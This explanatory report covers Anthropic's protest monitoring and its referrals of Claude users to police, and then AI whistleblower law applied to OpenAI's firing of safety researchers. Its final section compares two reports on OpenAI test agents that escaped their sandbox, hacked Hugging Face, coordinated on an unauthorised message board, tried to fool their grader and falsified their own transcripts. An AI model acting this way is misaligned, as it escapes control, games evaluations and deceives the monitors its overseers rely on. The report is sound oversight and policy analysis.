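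In the podcast, recorded in 2025, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city. Organisers of a protest there brought it forward because of a permit problem. Samdesk, a company that sells Anthropic alerts about possible risks, gave the security team about an hour's notice of the change. The team planned a new route and took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

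Ellison's story shows that Anthropic follows the timing of some protests. But in the passages Boguslaw quotes, Ellison does not say the protest was about AI or mention collecting information about participants. Security staff might reroute a car around a marathon in the same way. Ellison was also speaking with Samdesk's chief executive in a conversation that advertised the product, so he had a reason to make the extra hour sound crucial.

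A security manager at Anthropic said in the same podcast that the goal "would be" to move from reacting to events towards "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". Boguslaw reads this as an explicit aim to police people before they commit crimes. Anthropic replied that it had never claimed to be building a predictive system to monitor activists. The manager did say "predictive", but he was talking about threats in general, and security companies use such phrases freely. The published quotations support the company's position on activists, though Boguslaw is right that Anthropic's staff wanted to predict incidents.

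The job advertisement is stronger evidence for the Prospect's account. Anthropic offered between $180,000 and $230,000 a year for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" a list of global threats that included activism. The duties also included "OSINT collection on specific threats, actors, and events". OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is information that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, news reports and public records. An "actor" is a person or group. Together, these duties would allow the specialist to research individual activists, though the advertisement doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic has done so.

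Anthropic did not dispute the wording. According to TecnoAndroid, it said that activism was one of many categories of risk that a security team watches to protect employees. That plausibly explains why the word appeared, since corporate security teams commonly plan for demonstrations that block a door or a road. But the advertisement did not limit the category to violent or disruptive activism, and Anthropic could have settled much of the argument by publishing such a limit.

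### The person-of-interest process

Anthropic has also confirmed that it tracks particular people. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the company follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", which lets it "catch escalation patterns early". He added that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company reported to police.

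There is a good case for such a process. One angry message usually means little, and without a record each guard sees only the latest incident. A security team that keeps records can notice when someone moves from insults to naming an employee, and then to buying a weapon.

The spokesman's statement does not show how well the process works, because he mentioned only the people who went on to cause an incident. Five such people on a list of ten would be impressive, but the same five on a list of ten thousand would mean that Anthropic was collecting names almost indiscriminately. The company has not published the size of its list, the behaviour that puts someone on it, or how long a name stays there. It also has not said whether attending a protest can count towards "concerning behavior".

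### Reports to the police

Unlike most corporate security teams, Anthropic can see what people type into its product. According to an arrest report described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, the company monitors chats with Claude for threatening phrases and content and passes the more serious ones to human reviewers, who can inform the police.

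The best-known referral concerned the user who had threatened Dario Amodei in a chat with Claude on 14 August 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned his account and told the San Francisco police four days later, while Clubic reports a delay of five days. An Anthropic employee declined to show officers the full messages, citing internal policy.

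Boguslaw treats this as "pre-crime" policing, in which the company reported someone for speech and then withheld the evidence. The objection to reporting speech is weak, because a threat to kill can itself be a crime, and few people would want a company to ignore one that mentioned a rifle and a named target. The objection to withholding evidence is stronger. Anthropic told police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams, and officers could not judge whether that was a fair summary without seeing the messages. A delay of several days also fits badly with an emergency, although human reviewers may have needed some of that time.

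Anthropic disclosed more in a later case. On 24 November a South Korean man, annoyed by Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up the company's headquarters and send explosives as cargo. Anthropic gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police, who traced him through his IP address. Officers searched his apartment on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby, IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. They found no explosives, accepted that he posed no immediate danger and did not book him. Freedom Bunker reported that police were still considering whether he could be charged, because he had made the threat privately to a chatbot.

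Other referrals were unrelated to Anthropic's own safety. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after allegedly telling Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She said she had been using the chatbot as a diary.

None of these people appears to have come to Anthropic's attention through peaceful protest, so the published cases don't support headlines claiming that Anthropic has reported anti-AI activists to the police for their activism. The cases do show that referrals depend heavily on private judgements about who is serious. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it referred the Korean conversation to the FBI.

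A company also has reasons to report too much. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The lawsuit alleges that the company had identified the account eight months earlier. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expressed some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face significant liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. He expected the pressure to over-report to grow as AI companies became more hated. A mistaken report does the company little harm but may send armed police to the home of the person it names.

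Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. Anthropic's report on government requests for user data recorded no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. But as Tom's Hardware noted, the report does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, and all the cases above were such referrals.

### What the law lets a company collect about protesters

No general American law stops a private company from keeping a file on a protest's organisers or paying someone else to do it. California requires private investigators to have a licence, but it exempts employees who investigate only for their own employer.

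Police face stricter rules than Anthropic, which could keep a file that a police force would have to delete. A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, governs many of the federally funded criminal intelligence databases that police forces share. An agency may add a person only if it reasonably suspects that person of criminal conduct. It may not record someone's political views unless they relate directly to the suspected crime, and it must review or delete each entry within five years.

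Several narrower laws do apply to companies:

- **Secret recording.** California requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential conversation. An analyst may film a public rally but may not secretly record a private planning meeting.
- **Hacking and harassment.** A company may not break into a group's accounts, and following a person around can amount to stalking if it puts them in reasonable fear.
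- **Labour law.** The ban on spying on workers who organise could matter at Anthropic, where the guards who patrol its offices and OpenAI's authorised a strike over pay in September 2026. A security team that tracked their pickets would have to be more careful than one tracking a march against AI.
- **False reports.** Someone whom a company falsely accuses of a crime can sue for defamation in California if the company knew that its report to the police was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough.

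The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a large business what personal information it holds about them, and ask it to correct or delete that information. But the act excludes information that people have lawfully made public, which covers most of what a protest monitor would collect. It also lets companies keep data they need for security.

The exclusion may not cover conclusions that a company draws about a person. California's attorney general said in a 2022 opinion that an inference about a person can count as personal information, even if the business drew it from public sources. A note that "this organiser is likely to become violent" would seem to qualify. A protester in California could therefore ask Anthropic whether it holds such an assessment. Anthropic might refuse on security grounds, and nobody appears to have tested this publicly.

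The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives a protester outside an AI company's office in Dublin rights that one in San Francisco lacks. It covers personal data even when the data is public, and it gives political opinions special protection. A company needs a lawful reason to collect such data and must normally tell the person within a month, although it can rely on exceptions if people have clearly made their opinions public themselves or if notice would defeat the purpose of collecting the data.

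Private chats have more protection than public posts in the United States too. The federal Stored Communications Act limits when many online services may voluntarily give the government the contents of messages, but makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Courts have not settled how the act applies to chatbots. Anthropic's privacy policy, revised in September 2026, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than the act's emergency exception because it covers property.

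Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has urged the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Boguslaw fears that this would give AI companies more access to federal intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. Nothing published shows Anthropic giving the government a list of peaceful activists. An agency that received such a list would have to respect the First Amendment, but Anthropic would not need permission to compile it.

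### Which critic is better protected?

| | OpenAI's subpoenas | Anthropic's security monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A court rule that lets parties to a lawsuit demand relevant evidence | Mostly the absence of a law against reading public information. The privacy policy covers users' chats. |
| Notice | The recipient gets the demand in person and can read every request | Usually none. A person may find out only when police call. |
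| Means of challenge | A written objection, then a hearing before a judge | A privacy request with wide exceptions, or a lawsuit by someone who can prove a specific wrong |
| Outside review | A judge, if either side asks for one | Privacy regulators could investigate, but no outside review of Anthropic's files is publicly known |

Outsiders can document more harm from OpenAI's subpoenas than from Anthropic's protest monitoring. The subpoenas threatened to expose donors and confidential sources, and they took time and money from organisations that had little of either. But Johnston and Calvin knew who was demanding what, could refuse until a judge ruled, and could show the subpoenas to reporters. OpenAI had to defend its demands in public within weeks.

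Anthropic's monitoring does not seem to have harmed peaceful protesters so far, although they probably would not know if it had. An activist wrongly marked as dangerous could not correct the entry without knowing it existed. Telling everyone on the list would be unwise, because a person planning an attack could use the warning. Anthropic could still publish what conduct puts someone on the list, set a date for deleting names, and report each year how many people it tracks and how many it refers to the police. It could also let an outside lawyer check a sample of the files for people whose only recorded behaviour was protest.

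## Whistleblower law in California and Congress, applied to the OpenAI firings

To win a whistleblower claim, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 would need to show more than that they had raised safety concerns, because legal protection may depend on whom they told. The law may forbid a company to fire a researcher for warning the attorney general but allow it to fire her for giving the same warning to a friend at a nonprofit.

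### Which employees and dangers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Most of it concerns what developers must publish and report to the state. Its employment rules form a separate chapter of the Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces that chapter in full. The rules apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

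The chapter protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
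- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A researcher who tests models for deception clearly fits this definition. An engineer who designs a model's architecture may understand the danger better but probably falls outside it. Contractors do too, because the chapter refers only to employees.

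A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
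- evading the control of its developer or user

The act excludes lawful activity by the federal government and doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. The "single incident" rule would probably also exclude a chatbot that drove many users to harm themselves, one at a time.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. A breach is often easier to show. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million breaks those rules if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, and an employee who reports the failure doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger.

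### Who may receive a report

SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to "a federal authority", to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish an employee for such a disclosure or use a contract or policy to prevent it. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report critical incidents to that office and members of the public may also report them there.

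Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update whoever makes a report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. Luskin (2025) counted the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights among the act's advances, although her article is titled *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

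Anonymity may not last long when only a few people know about a design. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable could therefore use a channel that the law requires and still lack protection if managers worked out who she was.

Some staff may also think the act covers them when it doesn't. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), advises employers to notify all employees of their rights, although the act requires notice only to covered employees. A company that follows this advice should explain who is covered.

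### Proving retaliation under SB 53

In a lawsuit under SB 53, the employee must first show that her protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is higher than civil courts normally use, and it makes a large difference when a manager has mixed motives, as OpenAI's managers may have had.

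A judge can also order temporary relief, which might include reinstating the employee while the case continues. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the company loses, a court may make it pay the employee's legal fees.

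The chapter does not mention damages, so she would probably seek them under other California law, which SB 53 leaves intact. The act's penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches of the transparency rules, and only the attorney general can seek them. SB 53 does not ban mandatory arbitration. If her employment contract requires it, a private arbitrator may hear the case and the public may never see the evidence.

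### Section 1102.5 and trade secrets

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects all employees who report a problem to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it. The protection applies even if reporting is part of their job, and the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that it applies even if the recipient already knew about the problem. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53.

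However, section 1102.5 protects employees only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. For years this made it nearly useless for warnings about AI, since few laws applied to the dangers. SB 53 partly fixed that by giving developers legal duties. An engineer who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 can now rely on section 1102.5 if he reports that his company ignored its own safety framework.

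Section 1102.5 also has an exception for employers who act against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's chapter has no such exception, so a covered employee whose warning includes details of a secret design should rely on SB 53 where she can.

A company might also sue a whistleblower. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers lawsuits and prosecutions over the secret, but not dismissal. Read literally, it also does not cover a researcher who reports a design she thinks is dangerous but lawful, though SB 53 may protect her job if she reports it to the attorney general. If the company sued her, she could claim that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but no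 court appears to have decided whether such a claim would succeed.

Staff elsewhere have other partial protections. Sayidali and colleagues note that New York, unlike most states, protects reports of more than legal violations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities or shareholder fraud. The act may help staff at Google or Meta if their employer misled investors about safety, but it offers much less to staff at private companies.

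### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has been considering a broader law since May 2025, when Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

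Courts have experience with this phrase because federal law has long used it for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues argue that judges have never required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The word "specific" still matters, so a researcher who said that advanced AI might kill everyone would be less likely to qualify than one who described a particular model, a missing safeguard and the harm that could follow.

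The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo warning OpenAI's board members about foreign spies is the kind of report this provision describes.

The law would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with power to act. To bring a case, they would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury.

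An employee who won would get his job back with the same seniority, twice his lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require him to go to arbitration first. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as one of a series of industry-specific laws, including a 1978 act for nuclear energy.

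The federal bill appears to give AI whistleblowers 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, because it sends complaints through the procedure for airline whistleblowers. A lawsuit must follow such a complaint, so on this reading someone who waited a year would already have lost the right to sue. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but the bill sets that limit for lawsuits in court, along with a shorter limit of three years from when the person learned the facts.

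### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which had not sent it to the full Senate by autumn 2026. Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but Grassley's bill had included them from the start.

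In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a normal vote but that any one senator can block (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, on another bill). The attempt failed, and according to Legal 500 the bill was still pending on 5 November.

Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. Unless Congress acts before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the new Congress may be receptive. The bill already has sponsors from both parties, so the change may affect how soon Congress considers it more than how much support it has.

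Other legislation could weaken the protections that staff already have. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace state rules for frontier models with federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the office of one of the package's authors as saying that California's frontier safety law, SB 53, is among those it would affect. If the final text displaced SB 53's employment chapter before Congress passed federal whistleblower protections, California staff would have less protection than they do now.

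### Gaps and objections

Supporters of the federal bill want it to go further. Bullock and Arnold found that it met almost all of their criteria for a good AI whistleblower law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps insiders find legal and other support, also backs the bill but notes that it protects only employees and contractors, whereas AIWI considers it best practice to protect a wider group. Legal 500 points out that the bill, unlike the SEC's programme, offers no financial reward, which matters to researchers who might never work in the industry again.

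The remedies also suit workers paid mostly in wages better than AI researchers, who often receive much of their income in equity. Doubling lost salary would make up for little of the loss if someone missed the chance to sell shares worth millions. A court might count the shares as compensatory damages, but the bill doesn't mention equity.

Employers can reasonably object that the bill is too broad. It applies to any business that pays someone for work and covers any violation of federal law committed while using AI, so a dispute about a shop's payroll software could become an AI whistleblower case. Congress could limit the law to developers, but then a hospital employee who saw a dangerous AI system in use might have no protection.

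The bill's phrase "appropriately respond" is also open to dispute, because safety researchers disagree about how much testing is enough. A company might have to defend an ordinary technical decision before a jury. But the jury would decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable and whether the company punished her for reporting it, without having to decide which side was right about the model.

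Protecting company secrets is a harder problem, because hundreds of members of Congress could receive details of a model's design, and few of their offices are as secure as a frontier developer. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that an employee who copied confidential files had lost protection. Companies would want that limit to be strict, while whistleblowers would want enough freedom to bring evidence, because an official can do little with an unsupported allegation.

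### The European comparison

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Once someone shows they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove it had other grounds for its actions.

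EU law also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go to the press if the authorities received a report and took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go directly to the press if she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would probably fail to act.

The directive still protects only reports of a suspected breach of law. This requirement is easier to meet than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A researcher in Dublin could therefore often report a dangerous design as a breach. A researcher employed in San Francisco could also use the AI Office's channel, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against a dismissal in California.

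### One concern, six recipients

Suppose a researcher at a large developer in California fears that a new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable. Her job is to detect dangerous behaviour, so she is a covered employee.

SB 53 doesn't obviously cover this fear. She could argue that without readable reasoning, staff might fail to notice a model planning to evade control or attack computer systems, and that the damage could exceed $1 billion. The company would call this speculative and say she had described a general research trend instead of a specific danger. Her case would be stronger if tests showed that monitors missed harmful plans, or if the company had broken a promise in its safety framework to keep reasoning readable.

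The table assumes that her belief is reasonable. Section 1102.5 applies only if she also suspects a breach of law.

| Recipient | Protection now | Under the federal bill | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53, and section 1102.5 | Yes | Whether a routine technical objection counts as a disclosure under SB 53 |
| State attorney general | SB 53, and section 1102.5. Federal immunity for trade secrets if she reports a suspected violation in confidence. | Probably, as a law enforcement agency | Whether the immunity applies to a danger that breaks no law |
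| Member of Congress | Possibly SB 53. The trade secret immunity probably applies on the same terms. | Yes, by name | Whether one member is "a federal authority" under SB 53 |
| Contracted assessor | None under SB 53 or section 1102.5. The company's own permission may help. | Possibly | Whether an assessor is "working for the employer" |
| Outside researcher | None | No | Whether the employer had authorised the contact |
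| Reporter | None | No | Little in American law. EU law would protect some disclosures. |

Whistleblowers are safest reporting to a manager inside the company or to the attorney general outside it, though they often distrust their managers. A member of Congress may be more willing to act publicly, and the federal bill would remove the doubt about whether whistleblowers can go to one.

The federal bill protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who appears to have authority to investigate. A contracted assessor might qualify, but assessors want the public to regard them as independent, and the company could cite that independence to argue that they don't work for it. Under this wording, an employee might have more legal protection when reporting to a less independent assessor.

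### The firings under these rules

Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees, because both worked on AI safety and helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Wang also worked on safety, but the public description of her duties isn't detailed enough to determine whether she would be covered.

Whistleblower law would not protect much of what OpenAI reportedly objected to. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that he was told on his exit call that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, it supports the claim that he lost his job because of his safety work, but it also gives OpenAI a reason for firing him that whistleblower law seems to allow. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects conversations with an outside researcher such as Ryan Greenblatt, and the federal bill would not have protected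 them even if it had been in force.

The fired researchers would have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI dismissed them for what they said inside the company, such as Korbak's complaint about METR's access and Balesni's proposal on readable reasoning, and used their outside contacts as a pretext. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

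To succeed, they would have to show that the warnings met SB 53's definitions. A proposal for an industry standard may be good safety work without disclosing a specific danger or a breach of law. Their public letter can't be the protected disclosure that led to the firings, because they wrote it afterwards.

If the researchers got past that point, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed each of them anyway for mishandling information. Brief, spoken reasons would be weak evidence, but access logs or messages could still prove its case. OpenAI's public statement might also weaken its defense. In the text published by Financial Express, the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", so the researchers' lawyers could ask for records of colleagues whose similar mistakes it had forgiven.

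Wang seems to have the best answer to the accusation of misconduct, since she says she herself reported that she had opened the executive's email. But no public information identifies a protected disclosure that she made before OpenAI dismissed her, so her dismissal could have been unfair without breaking a whistleblower law.

### Anonymous disclosures to journalists

Many insiders in recent cases went to journalists, who are not among the protected recipients listed in SB 53 or the federal bill. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as AI safety concerns. The number of sources per case ranged from one to more than 30. AIWI found that in most cases, concerns became public mainly through the press.

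AIWI also studied six people who spoke out under their own names, including Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Timnit Gebru of Google. According to AIWI, all six tried internal channels first, and each case ended with some change at the company. The results for the six themselves were mixed. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but still has no job.

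The 16 anonymous cases in one year and six named ones over nearly a decade can't establish a trend. AIWI chose these 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, so the totals depend partly on its selection. It worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for corroboration. Its list contains seven cases about OpenAI and six about xAI, but its summary counts six and five.

Some of the 16 cases also only loosely fit the description of an AI insider warning about safety. One concerns slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Another relies partly on Pentagon officials, and the case about OpenAI's subpoenas relies largely on nonprofit leaders who spoke under their own names. AIWI counts a French police raid on xAI as a consequence of these disclosures, but the raid came only days after the relevant newspaper story, when criminal investigations were already under way. The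 Meta case is more persuasive because Reuters published an internal policy that permitted "sensual" chatbot conversations with children, and Meta confirmed the document was authentic and revised it.

The data also can't show that insiders prefer reporters to officials. A confidential report to an attorney general normally leaves no public trace, so AIWI would have missed it. Ten of the twelve months in the data came before SB 53 took effect, when AI employees had less reason to trust an official channel. Better evidence should arrive in 2027, when California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymised information about reports from covered employees.

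Few of the cases would meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold, even if the sources had gone to the attorney general. The report by eight people that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days is the most likely to qualify. The accounts of xAI's chatbot producing sexual images of children describe a grave harm, but SB 53 does not count it as catastrophic. The federal bill would cover more of these cases because it includes any violation of federal law related to AI.

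The AI bill would still not protect the sources for speaking to a reporter. Congress has protected such disclosures before, at least for government employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had complained to a supervisor and then told a journalist that the government was cutting protection on overnight flights despite a warning of hijackings. The federal law he relied on uses the same "substantial and specific danger" test as the AI bill but doesn't limit protection to reports made to officials.

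Extending that rule to AI companies would risk exposing design secrets, which can't be recalled once a newspaper prints them. Legislators could follow the EU and protect public disclosure only after officials had failed to act, or when danger was imminent. They could also add contracted assessors to the list of protected recipients. Assessors can understand a technical warning, and their contracts already require them to keep secrets, so this would expose a company to much less risk than protecting every conversation with the press.

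## The Hugging Face breach: OpenAI's own report and the outside inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board. OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood issued no separate findings. Greenblatt worked under his METR contract alongside two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Readers could compare OpenAI's account of its own failure with one by outsiders who had seen some of the same records.

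### Who chose the questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was fair, but it was also the most likely to produce a mitigating answer. The answer was largely yes, because many of the test's tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

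OpenAI also set the inquiry's dates. The period began on 26 June, when OpenAI said agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal servers, and ended on 13 July, when it said they last meaningfully attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The investigators could not check the start date, and nearly everything they read came from 7 July or later. The inquiry's scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

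The limits on subject matter were more important than the dates. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation or its planned fixes. They also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They therefore checked the agents' actions but left OpenAI as the only assessor of its own conduct.

The day before the agreement, METR had described a full investigation as one in which outsiders would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that this could take months and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was the narrower kind, and its title describes it as "brief".

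### How two days became six

The investigators' diary suggests that Korbak had good reason to complain inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. It initially gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, then the full message board late on the final day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

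On 3 August they told OpenAI that it could either supply much broader data or have them publish with a clear statement of what might be missing. OpenAI chose the statement because collecting the data would take substantial extra time, but it invited them back to ask questions and continue their analysis.

On the second visit the investigators tested how complete their records were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They then searched their transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15 and found three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple keyword search that the investigators could inspect. On a third visit the investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action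 that produced them.

The investigators learned only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have missed one of its most important findings. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming and filling the gap, and the investigators praised its staff as forthcoming. But the investigators had no right to the extra four days, and a less willing company could have refused them.

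The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had locked the model away and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

The investigators also had far too much text to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because they saw no alternative in the time available. That model had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators caught it making errors and presenting other agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

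### Where the two reports differ

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI chose it | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Records | Security and server logs, training records and transcripts | 1.2 million message-board entries, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff |
| Power to redact | OpenAI | OpenAI, for any non-public information |
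| Review before publication | METR and Redwood did not see it | OpenAI commented on several drafts |
| Main subject | How the breach happened, missed signals and planned fixes | What the agents did and how they reasoned |

The two documents aren't fully independent, because OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. The documents agree on the main events and which two models took part. Both found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks.

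OpenAI and the outside inquiry differ over what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI said the agents looked for solutions to their tasks online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the grader to reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

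The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers can lock the answers away, but that would not stop agents trying to make cheating look legitimate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

The two accounts conflict more sharply over falsified transcripts. OpenAI said that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which an agent had falsified the record of an action or its result. These falsifications were all small, obvious tests, but subtler cases would have been harder to find. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave the investigators,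 but OpenAI's report does not explain this. The discrepancy matters because a monitor reading a falsified record could miss what an agent did.

The outside investigators also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did it, a finding that a company might not have volunteered.

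### The warnings that OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI's own report contains the facts most damaging to its management. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

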